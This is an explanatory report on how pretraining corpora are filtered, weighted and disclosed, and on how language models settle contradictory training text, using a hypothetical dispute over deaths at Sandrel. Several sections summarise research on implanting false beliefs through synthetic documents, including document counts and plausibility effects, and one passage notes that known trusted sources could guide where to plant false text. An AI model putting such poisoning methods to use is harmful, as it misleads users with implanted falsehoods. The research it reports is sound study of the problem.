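Developers then run a language detector over the pages and discard the languages they don't want. C4, the corpus in which Zuckerman found his blog, kept only pages that its detector classed as English with a probability of at least 0.99. A page that mixes languages, like the union's, could easily score below that threshold. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimated that servers in the United States hosted 51.3 per cent of C4's pages. India hosted 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03 per cent as many, despite their tens of millions of English speakers. These figures probably overstate the gap, since a site written in Lagos may well run on an American server.

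### Duplicates and blocklists

The same text often appears on many web pages, so developers also remove duplicates. C4 kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage that appeared more than once. This prevents a single press release from being counted a thousand times, but only if the copies match. It would reduce forty exact copies of the union's page to one, but it would keep forty schoolbooks that each paraphrase the Sandrel inquiry.

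Removing duplicates less thoroughly gives more weight to pages that stay online. When the AI company Hugging Face built FineWeb, an English corpus published in 2024, it removed duplicates within each web crawl but not between crawls, because it found that also removing them between crawls did not improve the resulting models. A page that stays online for years can therefore appear in FineWeb many times.

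C4's makers also applied rules about punctuation and length, then removed every page that contained any word from a blocklist of about four hundred "bad" words. According to Dodge and colleagues, the English part of a single crawl from April 2019 contained 1.1 billion documents and 1.4 trillion tokens. The earlier rules cut this to 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, and the blocklist cut it further to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. The blocklist removed less than 8 per cent of the remaining documents but about a fifth of the remaining text, so the pages it removed were on average around three times as long as those it left.

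Many of these pages were not obscene. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 of them into 50 groups by topic and found that only 16 groups, containing 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read a sample of removed pages and judged 22 per cent of those containing "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those containing "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual.

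In the audit's best-known result, the blocklist removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. These differences don't explain why so little African American English reached C4. It made up 0.07 per cent of the finished corpus, and the removal rates imply that it made up only about 0.11 per cent before the blocklist was applied. Either most of the shortage arose earlier, or the classifier, which was trained on tweets, failed to recognise the dialect in longer texts. The amount of dialect removed also doesn't measure the loss of its speakers' opinions, because many speakers of African American English write in standard English online.

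### Quality filters and weights

OpenAI wanted to train GPT-3 (2020) on web text that resembled good writing, so it trained a classifier to tell reference texts from random web pages and used the scores to decide which pages to keep. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter from its published description, using Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit as the reference texts. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which they could link to census data.

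Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With other factors held constant, a school in a wholly urban county would score about 7 percentage points above one in a wholly rural county, and a school in an area with twice the home values would score about one point higher. Each effect is modest, and all the factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Schools in Democratic-leaning counties also tended to score higher, but the main analysis did not separate this from how educated and urban those counties are.

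Subject and style made a bigger difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. Yet the filter gave similar scores to 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. It evidently selected for the impersonal prose of news and reference works, not for accuracy. It would therefore probably score a government inquiry's report above an account by a docker's granddaughter of what her family told her.

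Developers then decide how heavily to weight each source. If a source contains *n* tokens and receives a share *w* of a training run of *T* tokens, the run uses each of its tokens *wT*/*n* times on average. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. Filtered web pages contained about 400 billion tokens and had a weight of 60 per cent, so training used each of their tokens 0.6 × 300/400 = 0.45 times on average. English Wikipedia contained about 3 billion tokens and had a weight of 3 per cent, so training used each of its tokens 0.03 × 300/3 = 3 times. On average, GPT-3 therefore trained on a sentence from Wikipedia nearly seven times as often as on one from a filtered web page.

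GPT-3's developers gave another 22 per cent of the weight to pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan and colleagues examined a public replica of an earlier version of this collection. They found that 1 per cent of its domains supplied 75 per cent of its documents, and that the BBC and The Guardian were the largest sources, with 1.5 per cent each. Together, the filter and the weights therefore favour established publishers much more than the crawl does. This matters more for a dispute like Sandrel, where Wikipedia's editors may well rely on the inquiry, than for settled science.

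Newer open corpora avoid some of these problems. FineWeb blocks adult sites by address and does not discard pages for containing a listed word. Its educational edition selects pages for their teaching value instead of their resemblance to Wikipedia. A Llama model graded several hundred thousand pages on this basis, and a smaller classifier learned to imitate the grades. This makes the criterion explicit, but later models then learn from text selected by one model's judgement. FineWeb-2 extends the collection to 1,915 languages, though *DCAD-2000* (2025), which presents a rival dataset, classes the amount of data for 1,794 of them as "very low".

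### Crawler bans and machine-written text

Paywalls and crawler bans affect what developers can collect. Software that doesn't log in usually gets only the opening lines of a paywalled article. Site owners can also use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all pages, and many have done so since chatbots became popular. Longpre and colleagues' *Consent in Crisis* (2024) tracked these files for the sites in C4. Within a year, new restrictions had covered about 5 per cent of the corpus's tokens and 28 per cent of the tokens from its most actively maintained sources.

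A newspaper that depends on subscriptions has good reason to ban crawlers, whereas a company with something to sell, a campaign group or a government usually wants as many readers as possible. Bans therefore tend to raise the share of promotional text among the recent pages that crawlers can collect. Older crawls still contain copies from before the bans, so a developer may have a newspaper's coverage of 2019 but not of 2026. Developers can pay for licences to fill the gap, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the public knows little about what these contracts cover.

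Models generate a growing share of training text. Some of it is included deliberately, like the synthetic part of K2-Horizon's corpus, and can supply worked explanations of subjects that the web covers badly. But if the model that generates it treats 31 as the death toll at Sandrel, ten thousand new passages may repeat the figure without adding an independent source.

The rest of the AI-written text enters training data through web crawls. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 per cent of crawled pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022, and that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. They ran automatic detectors on 5.1 million pages and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often they wrongly flagged pages from before chatbots existed. The estimate includes pages that a person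 wrote and a model only revised, so it does not show how often a model chose the content.

The share of machine-written text is higher in English than in other languages, and much higher in the lowest tier of PageRank (27.5 per cent) than in the highest (11.6 per cent). It is growing fastest on small sites with few incoming links, where a crawl might otherwise pick up views from outside the main institutions. Machine-generated text in training data predates chatbots. In 2019 the largest single source in C4 was Google's patent site, which includes many patents that software had translated into English.

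### What open corpora and tracing tools reveal

Outsiders can examine training text fully only when a developer publishes it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does this for its OLMo models. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds long strings of words in an OLMo model's answer that also appear in the training text, and shows the documents that contain them. If OLMo wrote a sentence about troops restoring order at Sandrel, the tool might show a schoolbook with the same wording.

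A match does not prove that the model learned the sentence from that document, and the tool misses sources that make the same point in different words. It is therefore better at tracing a quotation or a stock phrase than at tracing a framing, which a model may have learned from thousands of texts with no sentence in common.

Researchers can also study the raw text that many developers draw on. Hugging Face hosts an index of Common Crawl's April 2026 crawl that anyone can query to count the pages from a given site. *Infini-News* (2026) offers a searchable archive of 1.36 billion news articles from Common Crawl, about 507 million of them in English. Researchers could use such tools to count, for instance, the articles that mention the union's figure for Sandrel, but not to find out which of those articles a company kept or how heavily it weighted them.

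Even with complete access to the training text, it is hard to measure whose views it contains, because web pages carry no label for the author's nationality or politics. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, used clues in web addresses to try to assign a country to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, but could assign one to only 25.6 per cent. In a sample of their most confident labels, the country matched the one declared on the page in 41.4 per cent of cases. They treat this as a sign of how ambiguous a page's "region" is, since a recipe from Egypt may sit on a French server under a .com address. Labelling documents as left- or right-leaning is similarly difficult, but an open corpus lets researchers try it and check one another's work.

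### What companies and laws disclose

Companies that sell closed models publish much less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project by university researchers, scores developers on whether they disclose 100 items. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40.69 points, down from 58 a year earlier. The average fell partly because Wan and colleagues added 55 new items and made others stricter, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before.

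One group of items covers the basic properties of the training data: its size, language mix, subject mix, access for third parties, and enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. The average score was 15 per cent, and eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclosed none of the five. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size. IBM, the only company to score on all five, was also the only one to name its licensed sources. A full score would help an investigation of viewpoint skew considerably, mainly because third parties could access the data. The subject mix alone would not help much, since "20 per cent news" could describe very different sets of newspapers.

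The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, on a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A researcher could compare such a list with ratings of news outlets to see whether part of the political spectrum is missing. But the template doesn't require providers to disclose how much text came from each domain or how heavily each domain was weighted in training, so a skew among the listed sites could easily stay hidden. Providers must say whether they licensed data commercially but need not name the publishers.

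California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system available to Californians (quoted in Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them and whether it used synthetic data. An illustrator might learn from a summary which dataset to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). A political skew would be just as hard to detect, because a developer can describe billions of pages as "publicly available web data" and give a range of dates.

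Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, claiming it violates the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026), he found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional. xAI appealed, and the appeals court had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are working to comply.

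Lawsuits sometimes reveal more specific information, though not always reliably. In a copyright case, Meta identified just nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, it had used for training. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge told Meta's lawyers this seemed "rather fanciful". Researchers can also test whether closed models have memorised particular passages, which can identify some sources but not their share of the training text.

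### The case for secrecy

Developers' main argument against disclosure is that it would help competitors. Rivals can buy the same chips and read the same research papers, so the choice and mixture of data may be a large part of what makes one model better than another. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". CAIDP objects that much of this supposed trade secret consists of personal data and copyrighted works that xAI took from other people. That objection is fair for the documents, but less so for their selection and weighting, which are the company's own work. IBM's score of 95 on the transparency index shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other firms, which may value such openness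 more than consumers do.

Copyright gives companies a more immediate reason for silence, because disclosing their sources shows rights holders whose work was used, and those rights holders may sue. Wan and colleagues see the lawsuits as a disincentive to disclose, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. The law is still unsettled. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) describes opposite rulings by two federal judges in San Francisco. Authors can reply that they can't enforce their rights without knowing who used their work. Some opponents of copyright claims against AI worry instead about small developers. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2025) objected that another California transparency bill threatened them.

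OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's dataset in its 2023 technical report, citing both competition and safety. Someone who knows which sites a developer trusts could use that knowledge to decide where to plant false text. Common Crawl's archives and Wikipedia are already obvious targets, so naming such large sources would add little risk. Naming a small forum that a developer weights heavily might add more.

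The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues more broadly that the companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know". It supports California's law, but the high-level summary the law requires will not settle an argument about political skew. Settling it would require knowing how much text came from each site and how much weight that text received, which is also the information competitors would most like to have. Independent auditors could examine it in confidence and publish only their conclusions. At most two of the 13 companies in the transparency index gave any third party direct access to their data.

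## How a model settles contradictions in its training text

Even a complete list of a company's sources and weights would not show what a model learns when those sources contradict one another. A corpus might contain forty schoolbooks that give 31 dead at Sandrel, a union page that gives 140 and several memoirs with other figures, and pretraining labels none of them as correct. Experiments show that what the model learns depends mainly on how often each version appears and how consistent it is. Style has a smaller effect, and the apparent source matters in only some experiments.

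### Frequency

Repetition has the best-documented effect. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on factual questions with the number of training documents that mentioned the people, places and things in both the question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more of these documents, and the researchers found both correlational and causal evidence for the link. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data.

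Repetition in the training text also favours popular errors. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as the belief that blood type affects personality. The best model tested was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if the false answers came from the training text and larger models imitated it more closely. However, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites later work in which truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size.

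Frequency also affects whether a model keeps to what it has learned when a prompt contradicts it. If a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, a model can answer "London" or give the answer it memorised. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models and found that they tend to give the memorised answer more often for topics that the corpus mentions more. The effect varied between model families, and rewording the question could change the result substantially.

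### Scattered errors and coherent falsehoods

Frequency alone can't settle a contradiction between two equally common answers. Krestnikov (2026) studied this case in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch, which gave him control over all of their training text. His main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

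In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. A wrong solution that simplifies 3(2x + 5) − 4x might end in 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and the next problem might contain an unrelated error. In the other version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. Such a rule is a coherent falsehood, meaning a false claim or rule that a body of text consistently repeats in the same form.

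Researchers usually test such models by comparing the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer, but Krestnikov shows that this comparison is misleading. Suppose half the solutions in a corpus are right and the other half are divided equally among ten different errors. A model that merely copied these proportions would give the right answer 50 per cent and each error 5 per cent. The right answer would win every comparison, although the model had no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his error generator could have produced:

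share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false))

Here P is the probability the model assigns to a whole written solution, given the problem. If the corpus contains *K* random wrong solutions for each right one, a model that copies frequencies gives all *K* + 1 solutions the same probability and gives none to errors absent from the corpus. The right solution's share is then 1/(*K* + 1), and a higher share indicates a preference for the right answer.

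With four wrong solutions to each right one, the baseline is 20 per cent. Krestnikov's model with 86 million parameters gave right answers 36.1 per cent of the probability, nearly twice their share of the corpus, but still gave errors the other 63.9 per cent. The answer a user would see depends on how the software picks one. If the four errors were equally probable, each would have about 16 per cent, so software that always took the most probable answer would return the right one. Software that drew from these answers in proportion to their probabilities would return a wrong one almost two times in three.

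| Wrong solutions per right one (*K*) | Share if the model copies frequencies (%) | Measured share (%) | Measured share, solutions of equal length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 36.1 | 31.4 |

The last column checks for an effect of length, because shorter strings tend to get more probability regardless of content. The excess over the baseline looks larger with more errors, but each row comes from only two training runs, and Krestnikov concludes only that the preference doesn't shrink.

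A model of the same size had a share of 59.0 per cent with one random error per problem and a stricter selection of problems, and 59.4 per cent with an independently generated corpus. In the usual comparison with a single wrong answer, the right answer won 87.4 per cent of pairs, which would have suggested a much stronger preference.

The preference for right answers disappeared when the errors followed one false rule. Right answers then had a share of 48.8 per cent, or 49.3 per cent among solutions of equal length, and smaller models showed no preference either. The type of error also affected the solutions that the models wrote themselves. When the training text contained one wrong solution for every right one, models trained with random errors solved 52.8 per cent of test problems, while those trained with the false rules solved 35.5 per cent.

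When a coherent falsehood was more common than the truth, the model usually favoured it. Krestnikov tested this on his smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, by comparing the probabilities it gave to correct and false answers in pairs. The comparisons are fair because a false rule produces only one wrong answer per problem. With 40 per cent of solutions correct and 60 per cent following the false rule, the model gave the false answer the higher probability in 72 per cent of pairs. With 20 per cent correct, it did so in 90 per cent. These percentages count how often the false answer came out ahead, so they don't show that the model exaggerated the majority. A model that copied the proportions exactly would put the false answer ahead in every pair.

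### What Krestnikov withdrew and what remains unexplained

The paper's title refers to an explanation that its experiments did not confirm. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. A single false rule takes about as little space to store as a true one, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one. If compression is why models favour the truth, the preference should grow as the false system becomes more complicated.

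The first version of the paper reported such an effect. When Krestnikov used two false rules instead of one and chose between them at random for each problem, right answers won 79 per cent of pairs, up from 47 per cent. But when he later measured the share, it was 48 per cent in both cases. Right answers had won more pairs only because the false answers split their probability between two forms. He then tried a single false rule that required the model to store up to 64 arbitrary numbers, and again the share did not rise.

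He withdrew the claim, along with two others. One was that right answers do worse than chance against a coherent falsehood, a result that arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The other was that models of every size favour the truth over random errors, but on the main corpus the three smaller models gave right answers less than half the weight, partly because they spread probability over solutions that had never occurred. These corrections make the paper's remaining results more credible, but the cause of the preference has not been established.

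One false rule was an exception. It changed the result of the first multiplication in a problem by a fixed amount and left the rest of the working correct. Against this rule, right answers had a share of 55.6 per cent in the 86-million-parameter model and 62.6 per cent in the smallest. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Contradictions with other text might play a part. In a separate experiment, he linked problems to cross-checks from other areas of mathematics, and right answers then won 71 per cent of pairs against a coherent rule in the smallest models, up from 47 per cent. He did not measure the share in that experiment.

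Errors that vary from problem to problem can also escape filtering if they follow a pattern. Krestnikov trained models with up to 3.08 billion parameters on solutions in which one visible digit of the problem determined the error. The share of right answers was 43 to 45 per cent, compared with 55 to 57 per cent when the errors were random. The models still gave more weight to the right answer than to the error determined by the digit, and the lower share may reflect weaker arithmetic rather than a shift towards the false pattern.

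### From algebra to history

The contrast between random and coherent errors held in these larger models, but they are still small by commercial standards, and their training covered less than half of the training text. A 413-million-parameter model with an older design barely showed the preference. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

The use of algebra may limit how widely the result applies more than the size of the models does. A right answer in algebra follows from rules that a model can learn from other problems, but most facts don't follow from such rules. Krestnikov also tested ordinary text, mixing Wikipedia paragraphs with altered copies in which, for example, every "France" was changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The models gave the original paragraph the higher probability in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs, so they did not filter out a consistent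 substitution here either. He could not measure the effect of random substitutions, because they can produce too many different false paragraphs to count.

A model can't derive the number of dead at Sandrel from a general rule, so no rule favors the true figure over a false one. The model will therefore probably give the most weight to the figure that documents repeat most often in the same form. Suppose the survivors' memoirs estimate 90, 120, 140 and 200 dead, while the schoolbooks all copy 31 from the inquiry. The memoirs' weight would be split among four figures, even if all of them were closer to the truth. A shared script can also make texts agree, for example when a government dictates the news to many outlets.

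### Style and apparent source

When conflicting details appear in equal numbers of documents, those in more formal writing have an advantage. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote ten short biographies of each. Five in one style gave one set of details, such as a birth date and an employer, and five in another style gave a conflicting set. They trained Llama 2 on these biographies and checked which details it assigned a higher probability. Details from newspaper-style text were more probable in 63.9 per cent of comparisons with novel-style text and 60.7 per cent with social media posts. Details from correctly spelled text were more probable in 59.5 per cent of comparisons with text that contained mistakes. Each detail had only one competing version, so errors that differed from one another did not inflate these scores.

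Li and colleagues suspected that the model favoured formal text because such text usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they credited conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and added plain texts that mostly supported one group. The model then favoured that group's claims about other people, for whom there were no supporting texts. Its preference for newspaper style also disappeared when the added texts supported newspapers and novels equally, and reversed when nine in ten supported the novels.

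An official report on Sandrel could therefore benefit from its style twice, because a quality filter like GPT-3's would be more likely to keep it and training would then give its claims more weight. The second advantage is modest, though, and these results come from short invented biographies, not real disputes.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a model can learn which sources to trust. The researchers gave famous people made-up aliases and marked each definition of an alias with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, and definitions with the second never did. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions without any questions to confirm them. The model relied more on those with the reliable tag,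 by a small but significant margin, and the effect was stronger in larger models. In one test, however, the model relied more on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

Prestigious names do not necessarily have the same effect. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents they used to implant false facts so that the claims were attributed to well-known experts and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody in particular. The attribution made no difference to how far the model adopted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat on some tests. Consistency among the documents and direct support for the false claim mattered most. The two findings may be compatible, since the text carrying Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags had a record of agreeing or disagreeing with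 other training text, while the names in Slocum and colleagues' documents all appeared in support of the same claim.

The apparent source can matter more when retrieval puts conflicting documents in the prompt. However, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse a model's preference for government and newspaper sources.

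### Truthful "personas"

Joshi and colleagues suggest that models deal with contradictory text by learning to recognise kinds of writer. If truthful sources tend to write alike and agree on certain facts, a model can group them into a "truthful persona" and imitate it even on subjects where it has seen few truthful sources. The model could then avoid a popular misconception.

They tested this on Alpaca, an early assistant model, with the questions from *TruthfulQA*. Further training on truthful answers to some of the questions raised the proportion of truthful answers to the others from 39 to 74 per cent, although the two sets shared no facts. Training on false answers lowered it to 10 per cent. These scores come from an automatic judge, and human judges found a smaller improvement, from 32 to 58 per cent. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54 to 59 per cent,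 which is within the margin of error. Part of the gain on *TruthfulQA* may have come from a habit of answering "no", which is often correct there.

Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on equations by simulated writers, some of whom misused the arithmetic symbols. The model could predict how a writer would use a symbol missing from that writer's training equations when some writers were mostly right about every symbol and others mostly wrong. It could not do so reliably when each writer was right about a different set of symbols. On this account, a model can generalise from a writer's reliability on some subjects to new ones only if reliable writers have something recognisable in common. They might well not in a dispute like Sandrel, where the careful historian and the careless one write in a similar style.

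### What "truth directions" show

Some researchers look for truth in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of in its answers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to sort true statements from false ones. If one set of weights works across many subjects, researchers call it a truth direction. Joshi and colleagues used a similar probe to predict, from the question alone, whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. It scored about 65 per cent, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

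A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information that distinguishes true from false statements in the test. The model may not use this information when it answers, so it may encode the right answer and still give the wrong one. In the models trained on equations, for example, probes could recover both the true and the false result, whichever kind of writer the model was imitating.

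The probe may also be detecting something that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to a model in which they had implanted falsehoods. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, it usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. It made the same mistake when the claim was only in the system prompt, even though prompted models often abandoned such claims in an argument. The probe was evidently responding at least partly to what the model had been told, rather than to an independent record of the facts.

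They then trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. The probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers found that one probe responded to features for "normalness", including how culturally conservative a text was. This may be a quirk of the experiment, because the synthetic documents used unusually many words that express surprise. But if a probe partly measures how conventional a statement is, its output can't show that a model's conventional views are correct.

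### Training on documents that assert a falsehood

The experiments by Slocum and colleagues are also the most direct test of whether a coherent falsehood in training text changes what a model relies on. The false facts they trained into a model, such as a wrong baking temperature, affected its work on related tasks. How well the training worked depended heavily on the plausibility of the claim. The model readily adopted claims about recent events and subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, but its belief in blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, was much more fragile. The probability the model assigned to a false claim before the extra training was a fairly good predictor of how well the implant would work.

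The model typically began to adopt a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. Paraphrases of a single text were enough to change its answers to direct questions, but the model needed many kinds of document before it used the claim in other tasks. For Sandrel, this suggests that forty similar schoolbooks might teach a model to recite the figure of 31, but that exam papers, travel guides, obituaries and novels that all assumed the figure would do more to make the model reason from it. Giving a model more time to reason did little to dislodge an implanted claim once it had taken hold.

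These experiments exposed models to each falsehood more heavily than an ordinary corpus would. The researchers trained on one falsehood at a time, after pretraining, and half of the documents in this extra training were about it. In pretraining, ten thousand such documents would be a tiny fraction of the text, and other documents might contradict them. The experiments also tested only isolated factual claims, so they don't establish that training can implant a political outlook in the same way.

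A model seems less likely to abandon a correct answer under misleading context when it also knows related facts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, chose 995 questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, then added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent. In further tests they also asked about related facts, such as other parts of a mathematician's career when the original question was about one of his posts. In one such test on a reasoning model, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points where the model knew the related facts best and by 22.6 points where it knew them least. Models may therefore be more easily misled on subjects that the corpus covers thinly, because they have learned less that could contradict a false claim.

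Training can also make a model more willing to accept falsehoods in general. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model on documents about invented facts, each of which also appeared in a special tag in the prompt. They then put new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the model acted on a new fact without citing the prompt as its source in 9 per cent of responses before this training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

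Sutradhar and Roger point out that behaviour alone can't prove belief, since a model may only have learned to pretend. They therefore used a tool that translates a model's activations into words partway through an answer. Words such as "false" and "wrong" tended to appear when the original model processed an answer based on a false fact in the tag, but they mostly did not appear with the trained model. This makes pretence less likely, though the test covered only a short list of words. The trained model also gave up these claims under pressure more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

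Training text can instil a belief it rarely states. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They generated each set of reactions from a single belief about the self, such as being incapable, but words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2 per cent of the reactions. The models then took a questionnaire that offered one reply for each of six beliefs. On kinds of question not covered in training, they chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

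The training also changed how the models answered factual questions. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, even on questions that both could answer correctly. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only to mean a pattern of responses. They studied beliefs about the self, so a newspaper's unstated assumptions about strikes or markets might not spread in the same way. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a model can absorb an outlook from text that takes it for granted, which is how a hegemonic framing would have to spread. A mixed corpus would probably weaken the effect, because replacing some of the reactions with ones written from another belief reduced it more than replacing them with neutral text did.

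## Whether the political mix of training text predicts a model's stances

To learn where the leanings of real models come from, researchers need to measure the politics of a real corpus and compare it with the stances of models trained on it. Experiments that teach a model one belief at a time can't show this. The most thorough attempt so far is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), revised in 2026 to cover newer models. The team found that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and that the models' stances closely match those of their training text. The first finding is fairly secure, but the second is weaker evidence than it appears that the training text caused the stances.

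### Counting political documents

Ceron and colleagues chose three model families whose training text is public: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 (from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) and Pythia (from the non-profit EleutherAI). OLMo 3 was trained first on a broad corpus called Dolma 3, then on a more heavily filtered one called Dolmino 3. Falcon 2 was trained on RefinedWeb and Pythia on the Pile. They also examined two datasets from OLMo 3's post-training, one of example answers and one of preferences between answers.

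These corpora are too large to classify in full, so the researchers drew random samples, mostly of 200,000 documents. In the first version of the study, they checked this method by sampling an earlier edition of Dolma twice. The left-leaning share was 4.1 per cent in a sample of 100,000 documents and 4.3 per cent in one of 200,000.

Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then classified each document as left, right or neutral. They were prompted to consider vocabulary (such as "estate tax" or "death tax"), agreement with party positions, and what the document emphasised or omitted. If one model's label was neutral and the other's was left or right, the document was counted as left or right accordingly. If one label was left and the other right, Gemma's was used.

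Only about 5.4 per cent of documents in the pretraining corpora leaned left or right. Among these, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one, depending on the corpus. The post-training datasets contained less political text, about 2.5 per cent, but it was more one-sided, with a left-to-right ratio of about 6.3 to one in the example answers and 4.5 to one in the preference data.

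The direction of the imbalance is much better established than its size, partly because the classifiers make errors. On news articles that people had already rated, each classifier recognised only about half of the left-leaning articles but around 70 per cent of the right-leaning ones, and it labelled most of those it missed as neutral. This suggests that the true imbalance is larger. False positives, however, could distort the ratio in either direction. Political documents are so rare that if the classifiers wrongly assigned a side to just 1 per cent of the other documents, these errors would make up more than a sixth of all the documents counted as political. The first version of the study used a different classifier and older OLMo data, and found ratios from 2.3 to 12.

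The count also misses framings that don't sound partisan. An encyclopedia entry on Sandrel would probably count as neutral even if it said that troops "restored order". Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that "neutral" texts are often not completely neutral, but found that most of these documents have little to do with politics. In a sample of 30,000, the largest topics included casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic. Only 658 documents fell under government and elections.

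### From documents to stances

To compare the text with the models' answers, Ceron and colleagues divided politics into eight policy issues. A language model judged whether each political document supported or opposed a policy. If *S* documents support it and *O* oppose it, the stance of the corpus is

stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

The score runs from −1, when every document that takes a position is opposed, to 1, when every one is in favour. In the Pile, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives 748/1,374, or 0.54. The team's counts for the Pile give these scores:

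| Policy | Support | Oppose | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 1,061 | 313 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,697 | 887 | 0.51 |
| Expanded welfare state | 971 | 447 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy (alliances, trade) | 792 | 559 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 459 | 533 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | 1,140 | 1,568 | −0.16 |
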